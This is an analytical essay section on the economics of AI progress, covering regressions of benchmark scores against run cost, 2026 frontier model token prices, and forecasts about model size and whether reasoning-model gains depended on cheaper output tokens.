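Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, even while the price of reaching any given score was falling. OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case. At its high setting, it cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning puzzles.

To estimate how much of the progress went with higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same models:

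logit(Y) = α + β × t

logit(Y) = α + β′ × t + γ × log(price of the run)

Y is the score as a fraction, t is the date in years, and logit(Y) means ln(Y / (1 − Y)). In the first regression, β is the yearly rise in scores from all causes. The second adds a term for price, so β′ is the yearly rise at a constant price. If β′ is much smaller than β, much of the progress accompanied higher spending.

| Test | Models | Number of prices | Yearly rise | Yearly rise at constant cost |
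|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | best for their price | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | record-setters | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AIME, practice version | best for their price | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | best for their price | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

A yearly increase of 1.30 in log-odds would raise a score from 50% to 79%, while an increase of 0.68 would raise it only to 66%. Based on this difference, about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending. On the other two tests, the share was between 15% and 20%.

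This association doesn't prove that spending caused the gains. Reasoning models arrived partway through the period and were better and more expensive to run, so gains that the formula attributes to price may have come from their training. A company can also charge more for a model because it scores higher. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, adding price to the formula made no difference, though seven models are too few to settle the question.

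The regressions also don't isolate the effect of cheaper tokens. At a constant cost, scores can rise because the model is better or because the same money buys more tokens, and β′ includes both gains. Any benefit from the fall in price should therefore appear in the half of GPQA progress that happened at constant cost, mixed with gains from other causes.

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best score available below various spending limits. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, progress under a limit flattened out and was slower under tighter limits. The limits hardly mattered on AIME, a mathematics test, where a model that cost 10 cents to run did about as well as one that had cost $1 three months earlier.

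### What frontier models cost in 2026

The price per token of the best models has fallen little since GPT-4. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the $10 and $50 Anthropic charged for version 5.1 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A fast mode, which produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, costs twice as much.

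| Model | Input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | $16 | $80 | $32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | $1 | $6 | $2.25 |

Fable's blended price is more than twice GPT-4o's at launch, and its fast mode costs more for output than GPT-4 did. Few people would use Fable for work as simple as summarizing documents, but summarizing a million of them would cost $36,000 if Fable wrote only the summaries. If it reasoned first and wrote ten times as many tokens, the cost would be $216,000, more than twice GPT-4's $90,000.

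Customers get far more for their money from Luna, one level down. It scores 156 on Epoch AI's index, 30 points above GPT-4 and 6 above GPT-5, at about a seventeenth of GPT-4's blended price. Its output price is a tenth of GPT-4's, so a question that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs 6 cents. That is twice the price of a short answer from GPT-4, but the customer gets an answer from a much more capable model.

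### Erdil's forecast about size

Labs could also use the savings to build larger models again. In December 2024 Erdil expected the next generation of models in the first half of 2025, and gave an 80% chance that most of them would have more parameters than GPT-4. He thought GPT-5 and Claude 4 would be as large as GPT-4 or slightly larger, because labs could switch to Hoffmann's rule only once and small models would eventually reach their limits.

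OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fits the forecast best. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts its main training at ten times GPT-4's computation. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price as $75 for input and $150 for output, which Lockwood thinks probably reflects its size. But OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI data analyst Josh You suggested a reason for the change. He believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

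A model trained with less computation doesn't necessarily have fewer parameters, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of these models. Using a test of obscure facts, Li estimates that GPT-5 has about 2 trillion parameters, Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion and GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion, but each figure could be off by a factor of three. Whether the forecast held also depends on GPT-4's size. If GPT-4 had the reported 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-5 could be larger or smaller. If GPT-4 had 620 billion, as Li's test suggests, GPT-5 and several other models from 2025 are probably larger.

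Evidence from open-weight models suggests the opposite. The largest in Li's sample has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Meta never released its 2-trillion-parameter Llama 4 Behemoth. In his summary of 2025, which Willison quotes, Karpathy said that models had stayed about the same size while reinforcement learning runs got much longer. Erdil's forecast can't be judged with any confidence, but it looks less likely than he expected to have come true for early 2025 models, and more likely for 2026 models.

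Erdil also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold over the three years after that generation. This forecast is still unresolved, but nothing known so far suggests tenfold growth.

### Whether the gains needed cheaper output

A strong rival explanation is that reinforcement learning and bigger budgets improved the best models, and would have done so even if GPT-4-level output had stayed expensive.

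Reinforcement learning was a new source of progress that had little to do with price cuts. OpenAI released o1 and GPT-4.5 within three months of each other. GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's training computation but was not a reasoning model, scored 138 on Epoch AI's index. The full o1 scored 143, though it probably took little more computation to train than GPT-4o. tmychow found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend from smaller models predicted, so scaling still worked, but labs had found that they could get more from the same money in the later stages of training. Karpathy wrote that reinforcement learning offered so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up" computing power meant for the earlier stage.

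Budgets also grew quickly. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. Savings on serving customers could hardly have freed that much. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving users or final training runs. If serving took less than half of the total, cutting its cost to zero would have less than doubled what was left for research.

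The part of the price drop that came from thinner margins saved customers money but left the labs with less to spend. Only a lower cost of producing tokens makes practice cheaper, and by Gundlach and colleagues' rates, that cost fell about 14-fold between GPT-4 and Phi-4.

But reinforcement learning depends on the cost of output, which the rival explanation leaves out. If a lab's tokens had cost 14 times as much to produce, the same money would have bought only a fourteenth as many practice attempts. The lab could have made up for that with a bigger budget or a smaller set of problems, so the method would still have worked, but probably more slowly. This would have been much harder for DeepSeek than for OpenAI, because DeepSeek's route to R1 depended on base models that were cheap to train and run.

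If tokens had stayed expensive, customers would have used reasoning models only for their hardest problems. At GPT-4's price, a 10,000-token answer would have cost 60 cents, which a company might pay for a difficult bug fix or a legal question but not for everyday use. Coding agents need far more tokens. Willison noted that they can use so many on a challenging task that a $200 monthly subscription works out much cheaper than paying by the token. Labs would therefore probably have built reasoning models even if prices hadn't fallen, but later, with less practice, and for far fewer users.
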